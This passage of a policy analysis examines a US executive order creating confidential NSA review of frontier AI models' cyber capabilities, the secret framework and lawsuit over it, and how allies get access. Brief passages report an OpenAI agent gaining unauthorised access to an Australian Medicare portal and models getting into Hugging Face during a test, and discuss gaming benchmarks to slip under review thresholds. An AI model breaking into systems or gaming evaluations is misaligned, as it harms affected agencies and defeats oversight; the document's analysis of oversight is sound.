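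The order does not explain how officials will test a model before they know whether it is covered. Developers may ask about a model still under development, but the 30 days of access apply only to covered models. The NSA could arrange to test an early copy separately, or the developer could run the tests itself. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests at least some developers will run it. Those developers would need staff with security clearances, and the NSA would have to trust the results they reported.

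Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model long after those partners do, although news reports often described the period as a month before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still meet the order's wording. The order does not specify what agencies must do with this time or what happens if they find something alarming.

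The government's access comes with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine these terms closely before taking part, because the details had yet to be negotiated. The terms on use may matter most at the NSA. An agreement could limit the agency to evaluating a submitted model, or could also let it use the model to look for flaws in a foreign network. The order leaves the permitted uses to the framework.

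Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together. The order gives critical infrastructure as one reason for early access, but it sets no criteria for partners and does not specify who decides if developers and officials disagree. A final clause states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. The order also creates no enforceable rights for anyone, so a developer could not sue under it over a late decision.

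### Who would learn the results

The order calls for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer that submits a model is not guaranteed to see its score. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn how their models performed, but notes that the people who built a model may lack the security clearance to see the results. That could make it harder for them to fix any weakness the NSA finds in their safeguards.

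Section 3 does not mention allies or name any foreign institute, and the "other agencies" that officials are to coordinate with are American. The order neither requires nor forbids officials to pass results to Britain or Canada. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

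### One model's path through the review

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 12 April. The dates below are invented. The last column lists rules that do not appear in any public document, though the confidential framework may contain some of them.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order provides | What remains unpublished |
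|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | Developers can ask during development | What evidence to supply and how soon officials must answer |
| 18 January | Testers run the benchmark | The process is classified | The tasks, the number of attempts, the threshold and who runs the tests |
| 25 January | The NSA director decides that Heron is covered | The director consults other officials | The standard of proof, and whether the developer gets reasons or can appeal |
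| 30 January | The government gets access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Which agencies may use Heron, what for, and whether they keep access |
| 15 February | The developer and officials agree on the partners | They choose together | The criteria and who has the last word |
| 1 March | The partners get Heron | No required finding or approval | What happens if officials want more time |
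| 12 April | The public gets Heron | No waiting period after the partners' access | Whether officials may ask for a delay, and on what grounds |

By 12 April the benchmark result would be 12 weeks old. Heron's developer might have kept training the model in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The order does not specify how much a model can change before it needs another decision. The developer could be told in January that Heron fell just below the threshold, then release a version in April that was well above it.

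### GPT-5.6 and its approved partners

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request before the framework existed. It launched the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, 24 days after Trump signed the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes a notice in which OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government, which asked it to start with a limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

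These statements are good evidence that OpenAI briefed officials and then changed its launch at their request. They do not show whether the NSA ran the model, since OpenAI could have previewed its capabilities with a presentation or a demonstration. The request also went further than section 3, which gives the government time before the partners get a model but does not require a wait between the partners' access and the public's, when the limits on GPT-5.6 applied.

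Government records suggest that officials approved AI developers' trusted partners for pre-release access to covered models. OpenAI's statement that it had shared its partners' participation with the government might mean only that it sent officials a list. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, describes a government index of documents withheld in a lawsuit. The documents include 28 messages telling developers which partners officials had cleared for access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch.

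According to the index, the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD, which suggests that developers proposed customers and officials approved them. The index does not name the developers or the models, so only the date connects the first message to GPT-5.6. If the connection is right, officials were treating GPT-5.6 as a covered model five weeks before the framework's deadline.

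### The confidential framework

The framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials reviewed it with companies on 4 August, and those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration did not plan to publish it, and only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

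It is unclear how much say developers had in the terms. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft. But shortly before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text.

Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art". Under the order, by contrast, coverage depends only on cyber capability. A model as capable as Mythos Preview might have counted as state of the art in April but not by December, after better models appeared, even though the networks it could attack in April might still have the same flaws.

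The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download. An early warning could be especially valuable for these models because a developer cannot recall them after people have copied them. However, the strongest reason to cover open models may be that some are foreign, and a voluntary American review would probably not reach a developer in China.

Smaller companies have a different complaint. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Most small companies would lose little because they have no model near the frontier, but a company about to catch up with OpenAI would have to plan its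 launch without knowing terms that its rivals had already read.

### The submission of Astra

CBS News reported on 10 September that Altman has said OpenAI submitted Astra to the government for review. He had an interest in saying so, because OpenAI had just begun to release a model it rated Critical. His statement does not establish when the government received Astra, what it found or whether the NSA director designated the model as covered. Participants are not required to publish any of this.

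OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 30 days after officials presented the framework to the industry on 4 August. The government could have had Astra for the full 30 days only if OpenAI supplied it by the day of that presentation. OpenAI may have done so, since CAISI's agreements already allowed pre-release testing. A shorter review is equally possible and would still fit the order's wording.

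The latest message on the government's index is dated 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners for a covered model two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra began. It is unclear whether OpenAI also submitted Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, or whether officials have revised the framework since July.

Outsiders can learn more from British tests of Astra than from American ones. UK AISI published the number of runs on Zero Energy, their cost and the error in its set-up. Within days of the order, the US administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). If that is right, the order reduced what the public could learn from civilian testers as well as from the NSA.

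### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release models and which customers get them early, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

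The government first responded with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text, the trusted partners and the legal authority for the review. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did this despite a September agreement with the group.

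| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | National security; secrecy under another law; privilege |
| A draft executive order with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; secrecy under another law; confidential business information |

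The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), they described the benchmark and thresholds as classified, but not the framework itself. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Either someone classified the framework later, or the August description was incomplete.

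The privilege claim, which covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation, may also be open to challenge. Under a 1975 Supreme Court ruling, agencies generally cannot use the protection for deliberation to withhold a policy they have adopted. The framework looks like such a policy, because officials called it complete and companies agreed to it. That argument would not defeat a valid claim about presidential communications or national security. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

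The only document the government identified on legal authority was the draft order from nine days before the signing. This does not show that the review is unlawful, since officials need little authority to accept a model that a company offers them, though they would need more to stop a company from releasing one.

### Secrecy and immature science

The White House answered the lawsuit by saying that its tests might be classified and that it did not have to broadcast even unclassified material (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because adversaries could study a public benchmark to work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok explains. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, which would raise its score without making it better at attacking other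 systems.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the tests but much less to the rules around them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could withhold details useful to an attacker and still publish definitions and criteria. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from knowing how long the NSA has to answer a developer, or whether a developer can appeal. The identities of trusted partners are more sensitive, because a spy who wanted an unreleased model would know whom to target. Officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them.

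The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, added to the pressure with a letter that CBS News covered in September. Stan reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

In another defence of the administration, a Semafor columnist argued that the government has no established method to hide, because the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. He compared it with aviation in the 1920s, which still had decades of learning from accidents ahead. He argued that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private.

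The comparison with aviation is a good reason not to treat a completed review as a guarantee of safety. It is a weaker argument for secrecy, because aviation became safer partly through published accident investigations. Outside experts are more likely to find important mistakes when tests are unreliable. But if the review is meant to give the government a head start, publishing its findings would defeat that purpose. In that case, the administration would have to stop presenting the review as a check on whether models are ready for release.

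The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the risk that errors will go uncaught because the NSA director both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function each performs.

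This would let experts check the benchmark without revealing it. The assessors would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, because the Pentagon funds them and would appoint them. Outside assessment takes time, as acknowledged in the proposal. The assessors would avoid much of this delay if they checked the benchmark before a developer submitted a model and audited a sample of the decisions afterward.

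### Publishing the threshold

De Mooy accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some tests should be classified. She proposes publishing the threshold that triggers a review, as the government has long done for export controls. Those rules publicly list encryption key lengths and processor speeds, so a company can tell whether they apply to its product, while the government's assessment methods stay secret.

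An AI threshold would be harder to write than one for encryption, because a company knows its encryption's key length without testing but has to test a model to learn how well it hacks. A public rule such as "60% on the classified benchmark" would not help a developer that could not see the benchmark.

The government could instead publish a threshold for computing power, as Biden's order did, so that developers would know before training began whether a model would be covered. But De Mooy acknowledges that a developer can stay below such a threshold and still improve a model's hacking ability, through more efficient methods or additional training that uses little computing power. She would use the threshold only as an initial screen, followed by tests of what the model can do. This seems sensible, since missing a dangerous model could do much more harm than testing some models unnecessarily.

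Another option is to use a public test as a substitute for the secret one. Suppose the government reviewed any model that completed a simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts. A model with a long-run success rate of 30% would fall short of that threshold in 38% of tests. If its developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the chance of avoiding review would rise to 76%. A workable rule would have to fix the number of attempts and require developers to report all of them.

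A description in words would be easier to publish. The government could announce that it reviews models able to take over a defended company network without human help, while keeping the test networks secret. OpenAI's definition of Critical is similar, and UK AISI already describes its cyber ranges in public. Borderline cases would be open to dispute, but most developers would have a fair idea of whether to expect a review.

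De Mooy also wants a fixed deadline for each review. After that, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. She wants officials to publish yearly totals of the models reviewed, the time taken and the outcomes. None of this would reveal any test tasks. The totals would show whether reviews usually met the deadline, but they would not have settled whether Astra's review lasted 30 days unless they included individual cases or covered very few models.

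### Whether developers can refuse

Formally, a developer can ignore the review. Section 3 explicitly bans mandatory licensing, which *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets as ruling out an FDA for AI. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have required permits without a law authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

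Critics with different politics nevertheless call the scheme licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, described it to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same argument on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch. The Center for American Progress, on the left, stresses that the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier, which it considers an implicit threat to every other developer.

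The ban on licensing offers limited protection against such a threat, because it only prevents officials from claiming compulsory powers under section 3. They can still use export controls under other laws. Courts can also do little about an informal request. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, so there was no order for a judge to strike down.

OpenAI may have complied for reasons other than fear. It sells to the government, wants good relations with it, and could have faced heavy criticism if criminals had misused GPT-5.6 after officials asked for caution. The timing supports the critics' account but doesn't rule out these motives. A developer declining a review and releasing a covered model anyway would provide much better evidence. If officials then found another legal ground to restrict that model, few developers would refuse a review after that.

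Pressure could also come from outside the government. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the expected standard, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. A hospital buying an AI system might ask whether the system had completed the review, even though completion would not mean the NSA considered it safe.

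The choice of trusted partners gives officials further influence. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that it could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. An official could leave a company off the list without giving a reason, and its competitors would get months of earlier access to the model. The White House maintains that it does not pick winners and losers, but without published criteria, a rejected company cannot verify that claim.

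The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. That would make the scheme openly compulsory in some cases. A developer would have less freedom to refuse than it officially has now, but it would receive a formal decision that it could challenge.

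## How assessments and access reach the Five Eyes and other allies

Executive Order 14409 gives allied governments no role in the American review. Officials in London or Ottawa who want to know what a new model can do must ask its developer, rely on a testing body such as UK AISI, or hear from an intelligence agency that has seen the evidence.

| Route | What the recipient may get | Who must agree | Public evidence |
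|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to allied government | A summary, a demonstration or the model | The developer and, since mid-2026, often the US government | Briefings in Canada and Australia; Mythos Preview for agencies in the UK, Canada and New Zealand |
| One testing body to another | Test methods and results | Both bodies, and the developer if the material is confidential | Joint British and American tests in 2024; work on safeguards in 2025 |
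| One intelligence agency to another | Classified assessments or lists of flaws | The agency that produced the information | General statements about consultation, but no report of an exchange about a particular model |

The American government's role in the developers' decisions has grown. Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose the members of their access programmes themselves. In July 2026 The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that their partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The government's own index of withheld records lists 28 messages clearing partners, which is hard to reconcile with that denial, though the index does not show whether any of the partners were foreign.

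### OpenAI's plan for the Five Eyes

In the week of its 21 April demonstration in Washington, OpenAI set out to brief Five Eyes members, vet them and sign them up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios, the only source for the plan. Reuters could not verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to the Reuters story that Newsmax published as *OpenAI Briefs US Agencies on Cybersecurity Product* (2026).

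It is unclear who enrolled. Cyber Daily reported that by June OpenAI was offering a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to countries still waiting for Mythos. When OpenAI later described the governments using its cyber models, it named bodies in NATO, the European Union and Ukraine, but no agency from Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber defence agency, has thanked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, in guidance on using AI for cyber defence. The companies could have helped with the guidance without supplying their models, so this is evidence only of contact.

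Agencies often do not disclose the tools they use, so some may have enrolled without announcing it. Even so, the April plan is not enough to show that "the Five Eyes" had OpenAI's model.

### What each country received

Anthropic's dealings with the same countries are better documented, because ministers and agencies confirmed some of them.

| Country | From Anthropic | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
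| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview by April; not Mythos 5.1 at its September launch | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra for testing |
| Canada | Meetings in April; Mythos Preview by 2 June | No confirmed access |
| Australia | Briefings before June; an offer of Mythos Preview in June | Contact with ASD; no confirmed access |
| New Zealand | Mythos Preview in June | No confirmed access |

*AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks posed by Mythos* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Canadian officials planned to meet Anthropic on 13 April, a day before their minister. After his meeting, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, praised the company for working with defenders before any broad release, according to Global News. Canada got access to the model, Mythos, seven weeks later, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing. On 2 June Solomon confirmed that the government had access through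 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The centre is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency.

In Australia, Anthropic briefed many more organisations than are known to have received the model. Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that the company briefed officials from the Treasury and the Reserve Bank, along with 170 representatives of "Systems of National Significance", a legal category that includes banks, grocery chains, transport operators and health services.

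When Anthropic announced the June extension, it confirmed that Australian organisations would get Mythos Preview but named none, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. ASD welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government. Capital Brief then asked nearly 40 companies and government agencies whether they had the model, and none would confirm it, according to its article *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*. Several of the country's largest companies, including its four biggest banks, were still waiting to learn when they would get it.

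New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre received access in the same extension. Its head, Catriona Robinson, said the agency would use Mythos for cyber defence, according to B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore*. No New Zealand organisation had been among Glasswing's first partners.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand gained access, or were offered it, almost two months after the first Glasswing members and at about the same time as CISA. Information Age reports that only the US and UK governments had Mythos Preview before June.

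### How UK AISI gets models early

Britain's advantage came from its testing institute, UK AISI. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, developers give the institute models before release under voluntary agreements, and it has no legal power to demand them. Giving it that power would take an act of Parliament.

The institute can receive much more than access to a finished model. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers tried to bypass early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

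Parliament has little means of checking how well the arrangement works. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore usually learn about the institute's access from its published results, or from press reports when a developer refuses access.

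The NSA's counterparts in the UK have said that they have access to Mythos through UK AISI, Axios reported in April. The NSA's closest British equivalent is GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. GCHQ's staff might have run the model themselves, or the institute might have run it for them and passed on the results. With only the results, they could not have used Mythos freely on their own networks.

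Permission to test a model does not automatically cover using it to defend a bank. In April, British officials negotiated separately with Anthropic for supervised access by British companies, particularly financial firms, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American bodies did get it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had been clear that no organisation outside the United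 States had the model. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was coordinating with the government to expand access to international partners. That would fit a request made before 1 September, but neither company has confirmed when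 it received one.

The official's claim of a consistent policy can be true only if American agencies had finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before Britain tested it. They may have, since OpenAI said it had submitted the model for review.

UK AISI could still test a model before its public launch if the American government got access first. In the earlier timeline for Heron, the imaginary model, the American review ends on 1 March and the public launch follows on 12 April, so UK AISI would have 42 days even if it had to wait for the review to end. It would have no time before the launch if the developer released Heron publicly on 1 March. UK AISI reportedly needed only four days in November to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, so even a week would be useful, though a week would leave the developer little time to repair a safeguard.

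British ministers lobbied against the policy and announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* called this a reversal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report of the change. By then, the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for about six weeks.

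The only model that Narayan, by then the AI minister, named as being tested by the institute was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Politico had described a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model did not prove that those two companies had resumed sharing. The institute's November tests are better evidence that OpenAI had, because they took place before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch. There is no equivalent public evidence that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

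### What one testing body can give another

UK AISI records that it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results in November 2024. They published a similar exercise on OpenAI's o1 the following month. Each institute ran its own complementary tests using access from the developer, and neither government gave the other a model. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both bodies worked with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to strengthen safeguards.

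Sharing raw results can be more useful than sharing conclusions. Suppose two institutes each run a model ten times on the same cyber range and see three successes. Either result alone is consistent with a long-run success rate of about 7% to 65%. Pooling the results gives six successes in 20, which narrows the range to about 12% to 54%. The institutes can only pool their results if they use the same set-up and model version, which is easier when they share software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing tool.

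UK AISI has also made an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, AISI described it as a commitment to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Findings about a model can help a government prepare, but Australia would still need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI to run an unreleased model itself.

Published results reach allies without any agreement. On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told Australian organisations about UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview and noted that no defenders had been active on the simulated network. It also wrote that the model often failed where the test separated office systems from industrial ones, and concluded that existing defences still slow down such attacks. This went somewhat beyond the British evidence, because Mythos had got stuck before it reached the industrial part of the Cooling Tower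 range. In May a newer checkpoint completed the range. A direct exchange between the agencies might have corrected ASD's interpretation or warned it that a stronger version was coming.

### What intelligence agencies may pass on

A testing institute can publish its results, but an NSA assessment under Executive Order 14409 would be classified. In 1946, Britain and the United States signed the agreement underlying the Five Eyes partnership. Its members share a great deal of signals intelligence but not everything, and each controls what happens to the information it provides.

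American agencies express much of this control in markings on a document:

- NOFORN bars release to any foreign national, including officials from the other four countries.
- REL TO, followed by country codes, permits release to those countries only. "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" would exclude Canada and New Zealand, while "REL TO USA, FVEY" covers all five members.
- ORCON, short for "originator controlled", means that recipients need the permission of the agency that produced the information before they pass it any further.

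Suppose the NSA tests Heron and finds that it can break into a common router. If the NSA marks its report both ORCON and REL TO USA, GBR, it may give the report to GCHQ, but GCHQ must ask the NSA before sharing it with Germany or a British telephone company. The NSA could also include a tearline for GCHQ to pass on. If UK AISI found the same weakness in its own tests, the NSA's marking would not bind it, although its agreement with Heron's developer might.

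A REL TO marking permits a transfer but does not prove that one took place. The NSA might also need the developer's consent to share material the developer submitted, since the executive order promises companies confidentiality and nondisclosure terms.

Originator control encourages agencies to share sensitive material because they keep some power over its use, but it can also delay fixes for software flaws. If Canada told the NSA about a flaw it had found with Mythos and restricted the use of that information, American officials might need Canada's agreement before telling the manufacturer. More agencies could then know about the flaw while users remained exposed to it.

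No public report describes one Five Eyes intelligence agency giving another a classified assessment of a particular frontier model. ASD wrote in April that it followed the subject "in close consultation with Five Eyes partners". New Zealand's NCSC announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies had issued a joint call to action in June. The agencies clearly discuss frontier AI with each other, but they could have consulted and issued the call using only published tests and what developers had told each of them.

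### Allies outside the Five Eyes

Some European bodies have more publicly documented access to OpenAI's models than Canada, Australia or New Zealand. OpenAI reports that it gives NATO's core institutions access through the alliance's Communications and Information Agency, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. An attempt on UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, so NATO's busiest month used as many tokens as 3,000 attempts at that maximum. This indicates heavy use but doesn't show how many flaws NATO found or fixed.

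OpenAI also lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure that is under constant attack. These are OpenAI's own statements, but some results are public. ENISA used the models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and all four have fixes. Poland's national incident response team found six in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the search and tested each finding on real equipment. After MikroTik released fixes, the researchers confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks they had already seen.

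OpenAI also cites a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' incident response team, on a review of 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential flaws they had assessed. That rate doesn't cover unassessed reports, and the review used other developers' models as well as OpenAI's.

Anthropic's June extension also reached beyond the Five Eyes. Information Age, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan, South Korea and India among the countries due to get access, along with NATO and ENISA. According to The Next Web, ENISA started testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks that overlapped with the US ban on foreign access to the model, and still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

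Countries without access had to work from public documents. After the Mythos announcement in April, Ireland's NCSC said in its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model* that it had reviewed the published technical material but could not test the model independently. It could still advise Irish organisations to patch faster, much as California did from similar material.

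### Reporting to the European Commission

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", so the EU does not have to wait for an invitation to a briefing. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet those duties. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

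Signatories must assess four specified risks, including "cyber offence". By the time they put a model on the EU market, they must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, the tests behind that assessment and the safeguards. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim one. Signatories also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

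These reports go to a regulator, not to the people who defend networks. To warn them, the AI Office would have to pass the relevant parts to ENISA or a national agency while respecting the developer's confidentiality. The reporting duty also depends on a model entering the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, so it probably owed the Commission no model report at that stage. European officials could therefore receive the least information about the models that the US government is most worried about.

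### Australia's wait for a warning

Narayan described Britain's relationship with the United States as "built on trust", and regular contact should in principle make it easier for a developer to pass on bad news. An incident in Australia tests this. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. Australian officials made it public on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

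OpenAI therefore kept the information for at least ten days and possibly as many as 40, depending on when in August it found out. Australia learned of the intrusion at least 72 days after it happened. During that time, its security staff had no reason to look for the route the agent had used, which a criminal might also have found, and the portal's activity records may have been getting harder to recover.

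OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out which system its agent had entered and what it had read, but it could still have sent a short preliminary warning. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was already following such incidents and had published a notice on 24 July about OpenAI models getting into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, so an early message about the portal would have reached people who understood the problem.

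The case weakens the argument that access programmes and briefings create enough trust on their own. OpenAI's contacts with allied governments mostly concerned what its models could do for defenders. Such briefings also help the company win users, while reporting an intrusion has the opposite effect. Goodwill is therefore a poor guarantee that a company will report one, which is why breach laws usually set deadlines. New York's 72-hour deadline, which applies from 2027, and the EU code's five-day deadline would both have meant much faster reporting, but neither requires a developer to tell Australia. An allied government could make a reporting deadline and a named contact conditions of buying or testing a developer's models.

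OpenAI reported the intrusion late, but the Australian government could then tell the public. This one delay does not prove that OpenAI routinely hides incidents from allies. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the intrusion as one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency on its own, so neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had much of a routine to follow.

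### Shared defence and dependence

Allies run much of the same software, so they benefit when anyone repairs it. ASD notes that Mozilla released a single Firefox update that fixed 271 vulnerabilities Mythos had found. A hospital in Auckland that installed the update was protected from those flaws whether or not New Zealand's government had the model. American officials also have an interest in sharing, because a flaw that the Polish team finds in a router may exist in an American company's network too.

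Nobody in California is likely to search a Canadian province's benefits system for flaws, so Canada needs its own access to a capable model to check code that only it uses. Two British government pilots with frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. An agency that lost access halfway through such a project would have to finish it with a weaker tool.

The events of 2026 make that a realistic concern. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* warned that countries might have to negotiate access government to government, and that even this access was not guaranteed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described decisions about access moving out of open politics and into national security. When Narayan announced his success in October, he cautioned that a country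 that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A government with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still has a supplier if it falls out with one company, but the September request covered both. Freely downloadable models would remain available under an American ban. ASD reported in April that researchers had used inexpensive models of this kind to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. These models could do part of the defensive work, but testing them would not show what the next closed American model can do.

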